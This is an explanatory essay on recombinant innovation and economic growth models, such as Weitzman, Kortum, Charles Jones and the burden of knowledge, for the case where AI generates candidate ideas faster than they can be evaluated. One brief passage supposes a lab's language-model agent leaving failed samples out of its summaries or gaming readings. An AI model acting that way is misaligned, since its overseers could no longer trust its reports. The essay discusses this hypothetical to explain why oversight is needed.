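# Recombinant innovation when AI generates ideas faster than anyone can evaluate them

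## What counts as generating an idea and what counts as evaluating it

Recombinant innovation means creating new ideas by combining existing ones. A chemist who swaps one metal for another in a known crystal is doing this, and so were the designers who first put wheels on suitcases. Each proposed combination is a candidate idea, whose worth nobody yet knows. Evaluation is everything that lets people either rely on a candidate or reject it. AI has made candidates very easy to produce. People disagree about whether it is making evaluation easier at the same rate, and the answer matters for economic growth and for how quickly AI itself will improve.

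### Why growth depends on ideas

Economists separate ideas from objects. An object, such as a machine or an hour of a surgeon's time, serves one user at a time. An idea is a design or a set of instructions that any number of people can use at once, a property called nonrivalry. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, traces long-run growth to nonrivalry. One of Romer's favorite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar, salts and a few cheap minerals that saves children with diarrhea from dying of dehydration. Each treatment uses up ingredients but leaves the recipe available to everyone else.

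Ideas contribute to growth because they can be reused without being invented again. To double a factory's output, a firm can build an identical factory across the street, with the same machines and the same number of workers, and make the same product. Doubling the objects therefore doubles output, and improving the ideas as well more than doubles it. Income per person then depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it. One more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet made millions of workers more productive. Adding objects cannot sustain growth by itself, because each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before.

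To describe where the ideas come from, economists use a knowledge production function. Its standard form is

dA/dt = c L^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. L is research effort, usually the number of researchers. The constant c sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how adding researchers affects the rate of discovery. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the ideas already found affect the search for new ones.

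Most of the argument about growth concerns φ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, c L^λ / A^(1−φ). Romer assumed φ = 1. The A on the right then disappears, and a fixed number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at a fixed percentage forever. If φ is below one, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, and the same researchers produce a falling growth rate. Steady growth then needs ever more research effort. In the long run ideas grow at λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of that effort. (A φ between zero and one still means that old ideas help, just not in proportion to their number. Below zero, they make new ones harder to find even in absolute terms.)

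The evidence favors a φ below one. Jones cites estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that put 1−φ at about 1/4 for semiconductors and about 3 for the whole economy. With λ = 1, keeping the growth rate steady after A doubles requires about 19 percent more researchers in semiconductors and about eight times as many in the whole economy. One proposed reason is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a person must learn before reaching the frontier of a field.

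The stock A contains only ideas that work, and the equation has no term for candidate ideas. L covers both the people who propose ideas and the people who check them, and c includes the effect of how labor is split between the two jobs. This simplification is reasonable while the same researchers do both jobs at roughly matching speeds, but not once a machine proposes ideas thousands of times faster.

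### A battery material, from proposal to trusted result

Evaluation has four parts (screening, testing, verification and oversight), and the search for a good solid electrolyte can illustrate all of them. A solid electrolyte carries ions between the two electrodes of a battery, and it could replace the flammable liquid in today's lithium-ion cells. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (Cheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a good one is hard to find because the material has to conduct ions well, block electrons, stay chemically stable, survive mechanical stress and keep good contact with both electrodes. No known family of materials meets all these requirements.

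Generating candidates is easier than evaluating them. In a project of Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues generated 32,598,079 candidate materials by taking known crystal structures from a database and substituting other elements into them from a list of 54, a very literal form of recombination. Their paper, *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (2024), describes generating a billion candidates as "relatively trivial".

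Screening means ranking candidates by predicted worth before any expensive test. Here software did the screening, using computing time. Machine-learning models predicted that 589,609 of the candidates would be stable. Further filters, with the quickest applied first and slower physics simulations later, left 147, and requirements on cost, softness and density cut these to 23. The whole process took about 1,000 virtual machines less than 80 hours, or less than nine seconds of machine time per starting candidate.

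At this point nobody has physically tested a material, and a screen can be wrong in ways that its own benchmarks do not reveal. Vepa (2026), in *Computational references are not experiments*, checked a screen for sodium battery cathodes (the positive electrodes) against published laboratory measurements, using pass marks fixed in advance. The error had to be below 0.30 volts to count as good enough for screening, but it averaged 0.67 volts on six known compounds. For two compounds, Vepa could also compare the laboratory value with the kind of computed reference value the model was trained on, and the reference was about 0.54 volts too low. These tiny samples from a one-person project cannot establish how good screens are in general. But the practice behind the failure, training a model on computed values and then grading it against more of them, is usual in the field.

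Testing is finding out by experiment, computation or trial whether a candidate works. To test their electrolytes, Chen and colleagues tried to make four materials: three that had passed every filter, and a predicted new crystal form of a compound already in the literature. They ground the powders together, pressed them into pellets and heated them at around 500 °C for five hours, then took X-ray patterns and measured conductivity. Three of the four attempts yielded the same well-known compound. The fourth, Na₂LiYCl₆, formed the predicted structure, but its conductivity was 0.0022 millisiemens per centimeter at 100 °C. Simulation had predicted 0.12 at room temperature, and ions should move more easily at higher temperatures.

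Tests require materials, skilled labor, and time on furnaces and instruments. Robots reduce some of these demands. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic system at Berkeley that makes and measures similar battery materials inside a sealed, air-free box. Dispensing, mixing and grinding take a little over an hour per sample. Heating takes 21 hours per cycle on average, and each of the two furnaces holds up to six samples. Running constantly with full batches, the furnaces could process 96 samples a week.

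That figure is an upper bound on the laboratory's evaluation capacity, the number of candidates it can evaluate to a given standard in a given time. This capacity depends heavily on the standard. An X-ray pattern and a conductivity reading don't show that a battery will keep working after many charges. Stanford's *Battery material predicted by AI shows promise in the lab* describes a search that began with more than 12,000 lithium compounds, narrowed them to 21 by algorithm, and produced a promising laboratory test of one of the 21 after seven years.

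Verification is checking that a reported result is correct and was honestly obtained. It usually takes up the attention of other experts. An earlier Berkeley robot laboratory, the A-Lab, reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists questioned whether the X-ray data identified the compounds correctly and whether the compounds were new. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. However, Vepa cites a re-examination that found none of the syntheses convincingly demonstrated. Repeating the syntheses would not obviously settle this disagreement, which is about what the measurements mean.

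Oversight is the checking and steering of AI systems themselves, including systems that may mislead the checker. In the Berkeley glovebox, agents built on a large language model chose which compositions to make next. If such an agent began leaving failed samples out of its summaries, or found compositions that gave good readings for the wrong reason, verification might catch one false result, but oversight would have to deal with the agent that would keep producing them. Fei and colleagues made this somewhat easier by assigning different kinds of reasoning to different agents, so that a person can trace an experiment to either a hypothesis about an odd result or a pattern in the data.

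People oversee the agents with help from monitoring software. This takes up their attention and loses some of the speed that made the agents attractive. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between two human checks, and that reviewing every step would erase much of the advantage of using them.

Writers on the subject use different terms. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) uses "validation" for the slow stage, and Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, uses "verification" for nearly the whole of evaluation. They agree that AI has made hypotheses abundant, but that finding out which ones hold up is still slow and costly. Google DeepMind treats mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions, because computers can often check hypotheses in those fields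 as well as generate them.

### A two-stage pipeline

A bottleneck is the stage of a process whose capacity limits the output of the whole. The simplest model of research that can have one has two stages. Generation supplies g candidates a week, evaluation can handle e of them, and a share p of all candidates is good. If the laboratory picks what to test at random, and its tests make no mistakes, then

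good ideas found per week = p × min(g, e)

where min(g, e) is the smaller of the two numbers. Take g = 100, e = 80 and p = 1/50. The laboratory tests 80 candidates and finds 1.6 good ideas a week on average, and its backlog grows by 20.

If AI raises generation to 10,000 candidates a week and nothing else changes, the laboratory still tests 80 a week and finds 1.6 good ideas. The backlog grows by 9,920 candidates a week. About 200 of each week's new candidates are good, but more than 198 of those go into the backlog, where nothing distinguishes them from the bad ones. Testing a single week's candidates would take 125 weeks.

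The numbers are invented, but the worry is old. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that growth is limited by the ability to process ideas, not by their supply. In a September 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues, more scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses than a shrinking one.

The laboratory can find more good ideas by choosing better candidates to test or by testing more of them. If screening raises the share of good ideas among the 80 candidates tested each week from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10, the laboratory finds 8 a week instead of 1.6. Testing 800 random candidates a week would find 16. The gains multiply, so a laboratory that did both would find 80.

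Better selection also makes the extra candidates worth having. With 100 candidates a week, a perfect screen could raise output only from 1.6 good ideas to 2, because the pool contains only two. With 10,000, it could fill all 80 tests with good ideas. Real screens fall far short of that. In the Berkeley campaign, Fei and colleagues counted a sample as a success if it combined good conductivity with high purity. The success rate rose from 1.33 percent (one sample) in the first 75 samples the agents proposed to 5.33 percent (four samples) in the last 75. With so few successes, luck could explain much of this fourfold gain.

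Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one input makes up for too little of another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output, however much of the other is available. In the pipeline with random choice, it is zero once candidates are in surplus, because extra candidates cannot replace a missing test. Screening loosens this limit, since a larger and better-sorted pool gets more out of each test. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and it probably differs a great deal between a field where a test is a furnace run and one where it is a short computation.

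### Takeoff

AI research is also a pipeline of this kind. Its candidates include new training methods, and many of its tests are experiments that occupy expensive chips. Unlike the other pipelines, it produces models that can do more of the research leading to the next model, so in the knowledge production function a larger A brings a larger L.

Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is measured by how long that takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it in clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives his ranges as decades to centuries for a slow takeoff, months to years for a moderate one and minutes to days for a fast one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from an AI that fully automates software engineering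 to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate as 1.5 years if nothing holds the work back.

Evaluation may become the limit on research done by AI. DeBardeleben thinks much of science is heading that way, but he also states the main objection, which is that choosing and checking are largely reasoning, so machines that make reasoning easy should make them easy too. He replies that a limit remains wherever the work needs something that inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made. How much of AI research fits that description is unclear.

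A shortage of evaluation would slow takeoff and give people more time to respond. But a laboratory that had 10,000 candidate ideas and could run only 80 tests would also have a strong reason to cut back on checking, and the checks it drops could include the ones that keep its AI systems safe.

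## Recombinant growth and the cost of processing ideas

The standard knowledge production function has no term for candidate ideas. Weitzman (1998) added one in *Recombinant Growth*. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses plant varieties to get better ones, which can then become parents themselves. As varieties accumulate, the number of possible crosses grows much faster than the number of varieties. But turning a possible cross into something usable takes money and labor, so Weitzman expected the processing of ideas to limit growth.

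### From pairs to useful ideas

Call the stock of useful ideas A, and suppose that people combine ideas two at a time. A ideas can form A(A − 1)/2 different pairs. Some of those pairs were already possible a period earlier, so the number of fresh candidates is the difference:

H = pairs possible now − pairs possible one period ago

A candidate becomes useful only if somebody works on it. Let J be total research spending in the period, so that each candidate gets J/H. The function π is the probability that a candidate with that much spending behind it turns into a useful idea. The number of new useful ideas is then

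ΔA = H π(J/H)

The probability π that a candidate yields a new idea is zero without spending. It rises with spending per candidate, but at a diminishing rate, and never exceeds one. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, notes that doubling both the candidates and the spending exactly doubles the number of new ideas. Doubling only one produces a smaller increase. Weitzman's term "processing" is slightly broader than evaluation because it includes the development work that makes a promising combination usable.

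The economist Matt Clancy works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. He starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 percent of all pairs are viable. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield 61 more ideas, for a total of 210. If each test costs $1 million, the same rule produces the following sequence.

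| Period | Useful ideas | New pairs to test | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 210 | about 11,000 | $11 billion |
| 3 | about 320 | about 28,000 | $28 billion |
| 4 | about 600 | about 130,000 | $130 billion |
| 5 | about 1,900 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | about 18,000 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

At first the stock grows by 40 to 50 percent a period, which looks like ordinary steady growth. Between periods 5 and 6 it grows more than ninefold. Clancy points out that income per person over the past two thousand years has a similar shape, with a long slow stretch followed by a steep rise. He also reports that Roger Koppl and colleagues get this shape from people randomly combining the objects around them, and offer this process as a possible explanation of the industrial revolution.

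The explosive growth ends when there is no longer enough money to test every pair of ideas. In 2020 the United States produced about $21 trillion of goods and services, so at $1 million per test, a country that spent its entire output on research could test 21 million pairs a year. That is more than enough to test every pair in period 5, but only about one in seven in period 6. From then on, the number of useful ideas depends on how many tests people can afford. Clancy compares the economy to an animal population with unlimited food, which grows at a constant rate because each animal has a fixed number of young. Similarly, each new technology brings in income that pays for a certain number of further technologies.

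### What a useful idea costs

In Clancy's example, a test costs $1 million and one test in a hundred succeeds, so a useful idea costs $100 million. Adding candidates does not change this cost. In Weitzman's more flexible formula, researchers can spread their budget over many candidates or concentrate it on a few, but the result is nearly the same.

Write x for spending per candidate, J/H. The cost of a useful idea is total spending divided by the number of useful ideas:

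J/ΔA = x/π(x)

If candidates multiply while the budget stays fixed, x shrinks toward zero. Close to zero the curve π is almost a straight line, with a slope written π′(0). This slope is the chance of success that a candidate gains per dollar when spending on it is very small. So π(x) is roughly π′(0) times x, and the cost of a useful idea tends to 1/π′(0). Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's model in this form. Once candidates abound,

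ΔA ≈ π′(0) J

and H has dropped out.

To see how large the effect is, let π(x) = x/(1 + x), whose slope at zero is 1, and let the budget J be 100 units.

| Candidates H | Spending on each | Chance that each succeeds | New useful ideas | Cost per useful idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 percent | 50 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 percent | 99 | 1.01 |
| without limit | toward 0 | toward 0 | toward 100 | toward 1 |

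The first hundredfold increase in candidates nearly doubles the number of useful ideas, and all later increases together add only one more. Doubling the budget helps more when there are more candidates. With 100 candidates, it raises the yield from 50 to 67. With 10,000, it raises the yield from 99 to 196, because there are enough candidates to spend the extra money on. For this choice of π, the elasticity of substitution between candidates and spending is one half.

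So in a field that already has more candidates than it can process, AI can make a large difference only by lowering the cost of processing or raising its success rate. Suppose it makes each unit of spending ten times as effective. On the old budget of 100, the yield rises from 99 to 909 with 10,000 candidates, but only from 50 to 91 with 100 candidates. As in the two-stage pipeline, better processing makes the extra candidates worth having.

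This conclusion depends on Privileggi's explicit assumption that the slope of π at zero is finite. Suppose instead that π(x) were the square root of x, for x up to one. The number of useful ideas would then be the square root of HJ, which has no ceiling as H grows. With a budget of 100, 100 candidates would yield 100 useful ideas, 10,000 would yield 1,000, and a million would yield 10,000. Even a very brief look at a candidate would reveal a great deal, so examining more candidates would always yield more useful ideas.

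The better assumption depends on the kind of work. Researchers screening battery materials by computer can learn something from a few seconds on each candidate, but a tenth of a furnace run does not yield a tenth of the information. Most research includes both kinds of steps, and those that require a minimum amount of resources restore the ceiling.

### Halting, steady and explosive growth

Long-run growth in this model comes from a loop in which ideas raise output and output pays for research. Take the case where candidates abound and each useful idea costs q. If every idea in the stock supports b dollars of output a year, and society spends a share s of output on research, then the stock of ideas grows each year by the fraction

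ΔA/A = s b/q

With q at $100 million, b at $10 million and s at 10 percent, growth is 1 percent a year. Halving q, the cost of processing, raises growth to 2 percent. If q stays at $100 million, generating a thousand times as many candidate ideas leaves growth at 1 percent.

Weitzman's three long-run cases differ in how the difficulty of processing ideas changes as knowledge accumulates. If q stays constant, growth is steady. If ideas become harder to combine, perhaps because each one is already a large bundle of older ideas, q rises and growth slows. Growth can even halt if ideas are important enough for progress. If ideas become easier to combine, q falls, growth speeds up, and output can in principle become infinite in a finite time. Clancy gives AI that helps find viable combinations as one possible reason for this last case. He also says that Weitzman identified the conditions for each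 case but could not tell which holds.

Estimates by Bloom and colleagues suggest that q has been rising, and that growth has continued because societies kept adding researchers.

Tsur and Zemel show how growth can fail to start. Weitzman had simply assumed that a fixed share of output goes to research, whereas they let society choose the share that serves it best. In the long run the best share does settle at a constant, which supports Weitzman's shortcut. But growth continues only if the long-run return on investment is higher than the rate at which people discount the future. Their formula for the growth rate is

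g = (r − ρ)/σ

where r is the long-run return, ρ is the discount rate, and σ measures how reluctant people are to let their consumption vary over time. The return r depends on π′(0), the success bought per dollar, and H appears nowhere. An economy that meets the condition can still stagnate if it starts with too little capital, because research is then never worth its cost.

Growth is sensitive to the cost of processing ideas. Suppose capital earns a third of income, r is 6 percent, ρ is 3 percent and σ is 2. Growth is then 1.5 percent a year. In the standard version of the model, doubling the success each dollar buys raises r to about 9.5 percent and growth to about 3.3 percent. If the success each dollar buys falls to about 35 percent of its original level, r drops to 3 percent and growth stops.

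### When only the best idea counts

Weitzman sorts ideas into useful and useless, which leaves out how much a new idea improves on an old one. Clancy remarks that the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than the candle, and hardly at all because it gave people a second source of light.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built a model to explain why American research employment had risen sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random from a fixed probability distribution, and producers use only the best technique found so far. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), an idea earns a patent only if it beats every previous idea for the same product.

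Let K be the number of draws that researchers have evaluated, Z the quality of the best one, and F̄(x) the chance that a single draw beats x. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that K F̄(Z) stabilizes as K grows. The next draw is as likely as any other to be the best of the whole set, so its chance of setting a record is about 1/K. Jones compares this with daily temperatures: after K days of measurements, today has a 1/K chance of being the hottest, ignoring seasons and climate change. The chance that the next draw beats the current best is F̄(Z) by definition, so F̄(Z) is about 1/K, apart from random variation.

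The randomness in K F̄(Z) does not grow with K. The probability that K F̄(Z) is at least m is (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows, whatever distribution the ideas come from. For example, the chance that K F̄(Z) is above 3 is only about 5 percent.

How much extra draws improve the best idea depends on how quickly very good ideas become rare in the tail of the distribution. In a Pareto distribution, they become rare slowly. The probability that a draw exceeds x is F̄(x) = x^(−β), where a higher β means a thinner tail. If K is the number of evaluated draws and Z is the quality of the best one, K/Z^β stabilizes only if Z grows in proportion to K^(1/β). With β = 3, each thousandfold increase in evaluated draws multiplies the quality of the best idea by ten.

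With an exponential tail, F̄(x) = e^(−x), Z grows only with the logarithm of K. Increasing the number of draws from a million to a billion raises the value of the best idea by half, from about 13.8 to about 20.7. Increasing it from a billion to a trillion adds only a third. A normal distribution has an even thinner tail. Clancy calculates that if productivity follows a standard normal distribution, a researcher needs about two tries to beat a productivity of 0, about six to beat 1, and more than three million to beat 5.

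Kortum's explanation of the patent record follows from the 1/K rule. If researchers have made a million draws for some product and make 20,000 more this year, they can expect about 0.02 new records. Once the total reaches ten million, they need 200,000 draws a year to expect the same 0.02. A constant flow of patents therefore requires more and more research. For productivity to grow steadily as well, each patent must on average improve on what came before by a constant percentage, and Kortum shows that this requires a Pareto tail.

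Jones was uncomfortable needing such a special distribution, and he noticed that Kortum had left out recombination, so he added it by treating ideas as recipes. Each of N ingredients is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes and thirty make about a billion. With an exponential tail, going from twenty to thirty ingredients raises the productivity of the best recipe by half, the same proportion as the increase in ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows at a steady percentage, so does productivity, because the rapid growth in combinations offsets the scarcity of very good ones.

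This balance holds for a fairly wide class of thin-tailed distributions, including the normal, but fails outside that class. With a lognormal distribution, whose tail is somewhat fatter, growth keeps accelerating. With the very thin tail of the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, productivity rises by constant amounts, so its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

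Jones counts only ingredients whose recipes researchers have already evaluated, so an AI system that merely proposes a thousand times as many recipes does not change K, the number of recipes evaluated. Properly evaluating a thousand times as many would improve the best idea by a factor of ten, by half, or by less, depending on the tail of the distribution of idea quality, which nobody has measured directly.

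### What patents reveal about the tail

The two models make different predictions about patents. Under Kortum's assumptions, each new idea improves on the last by a percentage that does not shrink, so a constant flow of ideas is enough to sustain steady growth. With thin tails, a typical new idea is only slightly better than the previous best, so steady growth needs an exponentially rising flow.

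Kortum pointed out that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones extended the series to 2019, when the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them of American origin. Jones calculated that, under Kortum's assumptions, this rise in patents would imply an eightfold rise in economic growth, which did not happen.

Changes in patent law could explain much of the increase, so Jones also looked at other measures. The number of patents granted grew in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before the main legal changes had their effect. The number of "breakthrough" patents, which Bryan Kelly and colleagues identified by comparing each patent's text with earlier and later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Annual academic publications have grown between fivefold and ninefold since 1970, depending on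 the database.

This evidence counts more clearly against a constant flow of new ideas than for a steadily growing one. Breakthrough patents fell sharply in the Second World War, stayed fairly level from 1950 to 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002, but economic growth did not follow this pattern. Kortum also left out foreign patents because they mostly result from research done elsewhere, and he cites work that found no trend in domestic patenting between 1952 and 1990 in France, Germany, Britain or the United States. Publications are an even weaker measure, because a paper can be published without improving on the best existing method.

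### Who sorts the recipes

Jones addresses a difficulty raised by the total of 2^N recipes. If each researcher evaluates a few new ingredients a year, the number of recipes those ingredients add soon becomes astronomical. He answers that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate. When Paul Romer presented his own calculations about combinations, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. People can reject a combination like that without testing it in a laboratory. Jones adds that chess grandmasters often find the move that a computer would choose after searching billions of positions. And the number of ideas that beat the previous best grows only in line with the number of researchers, so each researcher would have to study only a constant number of them.

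Clancy objects that this makes the sorting free. As he reads Jones's model, people first look through the whole space of combinations at no cost, then spend resources only on the promising ones. If looking costs anything at all, the model no longer produces steady growth, because the number of recipes grows much faster than even an exponentially growing research budget. When the number of evaluated draws grows only exponentially, an exponential tail makes productivity rise by a constant amount each year, so its growth rate falls. For example, if draws double every year, starting from one, productivity rises by half between years 20 and 30, but by only a tenth between years 100 and 110.

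Jones also assumes that each recipe's productivity is an independent draw, so knowing how one recipe performs reveals nothing about the others. This makes free sorting harder to defend. If the assumption were literally true, nobody could reject chicken ice cream without tasting it, but people do so because they know what chicken and ice cream are like in other dishes. Sorting recipes without trying them requires related recipes to have related values. Jones mentions correlation between recipes as a useful extension, and expects his results to hold if the correlation dies off quickly.

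Growth could continue despite Clancy's objection if the distribution of productivity has a fat tail, meaning that extremely productive technologies are not so rare. An exponentially growing number of draws is then enough for steady growth, as in Kortum's model. If people can also search all the combinations efficiently, growth is faster than exponential, and the budget for exploring them keeps growing too. Clancy hopes for this outcome but doubts it, because innovation seems to have become much harder.

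### What AI adds through access and through search

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) distinguish two ways AI could reduce the work of sorting ideas. It can give researchers access to more existing knowledge, as a search engine for scientific papers does, and it can predict which combinations of that knowledge will be valuable. One of their examples is Atomwise, a company whose software predicts which molecules might make good drugs.

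In their model a single researcher can reach A^φ of the A ideas in existence, with φ between zero and one. If φ is one half and there are 400 ideas, each researcher can reach 20 of them, or 5 percent. When the stock grows to 1,600, each can reach 40, which is only 2.5 percent. (This shrinking share is their version of the burden of knowledge.) A researcher with 20 ideas can form 2^20 combinations, about a million. Call this number Z, which here counts combinations and no longer measures the best idea. Discoveries per researcher are proportional to

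(Z^θ − 1)/θ

where θ measures the ability to search. At θ = 1 discoveries rise in step with the number of combinations. As θ falls toward zero, the expression approaches the natural logarithm of Z, and discoveries rise only in step with the number of ideas that the researcher can reach.

A small difference in θ has large effects. Going from 20 accessible ideas to 40 doubles discoveries when θ is 0, from 13.9 to 27.7, but raises them fivefold when θ is 0.1, from 30 to 150. A higher θ also increases the benefit of collaboration. If two researchers each know 20 ideas that the other doesn't, and θ is 0.1, they make 60 discoveries working separately and 150 working together. When θ is 0, they make the same number either way.

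Better access raises φ, which permanently raises the model's long-run growth rate, λn/(1 − φ). If λ is 1 and the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. Better search raises θ, which speeds up growth for a while and leaves the economy richer than it would have been, but Agrawal and colleagues expect the growth rate to return to its old level.

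They expect this because they assume that θ falls back to zero as knowledge accumulates, since the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any technology to search well. Clancy points out that 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. The US patent office's detailed classification has more than 150,000 categories. If each counts as one idea, the number of combinations has more than 45,000 digits.

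Growth in the model depends heavily on the assumption that θ fades to zero. If θ instead stayed at 0.1 forever, discoveries per researcher would equal 7.5 percent of the existing stock with 400 ideas, 9.4 percent with 1,600, and about 40 percent with 6,400. This percentage shows how growth behaves when the number of researchers is fixed. Agrawal and colleagues show that any θ that stays above zero, however small, eventually makes growth accelerate without bound. They say they find the fading case appealing partly because it avoids this result, which no actual economy could sustain. That is a sensible reason to model θ as fading, but it isn't evidence about what AI can do.

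A good search can skip most of the possible combinations, so their number does not settle the matter either. Agrawal and colleagues describe the possibilities as a landscape in which height stands for value. An innovator who starts from a known success and changes one ingredient at a time can examine only as many neighbors as there are ingredients. They match this local search to the case θ = 0. The landscape becomes more rugged when the value of each ingredient depends on many others, and local search then tends to get stuck on a minor peak. They think deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, may be especially helpful on rugged landscapes because it can find complicated patterns in large amounts of data. The benefit would last only if prediction improved as fast as the landscape grew larger and more rugged, and the model has no mechanism that determines whether it does.

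It also has no separate cost for testing. It assumes that a researcher who finds a valuable combination has made a discovery, without having to synthesize a molecule or run a trial. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) treat testing as a separate stage and warn that better predictions may not bring gains without heavy investment in testing capacity.

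## The burden of knowledge and who can judge a distant combination

Agrawal and colleagues built the burden of knowledge into their model of search as an assumption. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones worked out how inventors would respond to it. (Charles Jones, who modeled ideas as recipes, is a different economist.)

### Depth, breadth and teams

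In Benjamin Jones's model, inventors have to learn a subject up to its frontier before they can add to it. Earlier discoveries determine how far away the frontier is, which is the depth of the subject. Inventors choose their breadth, meaning how much neighboring knowledge they learn to that depth. The amount to learn is the product of the two:

learning = breadth × depth

Inventors with broader knowledge have more ideas and can carry out more of them alone, while those with narrower knowledge have to find partners and spend time coordinating with them. But gaining that breadth takes extra years of study, during which they don't invent anything.

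Suppose depth doubles over a few generations. Inventors would have to learn twice as much to keep the same breadth. If they learn only 25 percent more, their breadth falls to 1.25/2, or 62.5 percent of what it was, and a project that one person used to cover now takes two people.

The model implies that inventors will start later as knowledge accumulates. If depth grows fast enough, they will also specialize more and work in larger teams. Across fields at any one time, the model predicts narrower specialists and bigger teams in deeper fields, but not longer training. People can choose their field and would avoid one that demanded extra years of study for the same income, so inventors in deep fields narrow their expertise instead.

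Benjamin Jones tested these predictions on US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, using public records to find inventors' ages. The age at first invention rose by just over half a year per decade. The number of inventors per patent rose by about 17 percent per decade, and the chance that an inventor's next patent would be in a different field fell by about 6 percent per decade. At these rates, over thirty years teams would become 60 percent larger, switching between fields would fall by about a sixth, and inventors would be about two years older at their first patent.

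Other causes could produce some of the same trends. Cheaper communication, for example, makes large teams easier to run. But it would not explain why, as Jones predicted and found, deeper fields had larger teams and narrower specialists while inventors in all fields started at similar ages.

The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. Symbolic equations replaced the wordy geometric algebra of the Greeks, and chemists do not have to study alchemy first. Such discoveries reduce the amount people must learn in a field. The patent trends suggest that they were too rare to stop the total amount to learn from growing over the period Jones studied.

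### Two measures of research productivity

If inventors start later and cover less ground, each one should produce less. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report a sharp decline of this kind, though their method cannot tell whether the burden of knowledge caused it. They start from the equation

productivity growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

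The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the cost of a skilled worker. Research productivity is growth divided by that number, so it falls whenever the number rises and growth does not.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes their interpretation, expresses this as a fall in research productivity of about 7 percent a year between 1971 and 2014. It also reports their findings that yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, and that research effort across the economy has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

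Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the baseline. It uses a somewhat higher estimate of 25 times as many researchers, but points out that chips had meanwhile become about 32 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore added about 32 million times as many transistors per unit of area as the first, or more than a million times as many per researcher. Economists care about percentages because they measure living standards that way, but a constant percentage is a demanding standard for judging whether ideas have become harder to find.

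Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from economic growth, so anything that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. In an example from Asterisk, if farmers never bought better seeds, yields would stagnate even though the research had worked.

To separate the two, Fort and colleagues matched patents to census records of US private firms from 1977 to 2021. In these records, too, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. Among firms listed on the stock market they fell, although even these firms got more breakthrough patents per dollar. The response of patents to spending also strengthened. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more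 on research got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the mid-2010s it got about 4.8 percent more. (The estimates compare each firm with itself over time, but do not prove that the spending caused the patents.)

Firms that patented more also continued to grow faster, and the link between patents and growth in sales per worker was strongest in the latest years. But the growth that all firms shared, regardless of their patents, weakened, especially after 2002.

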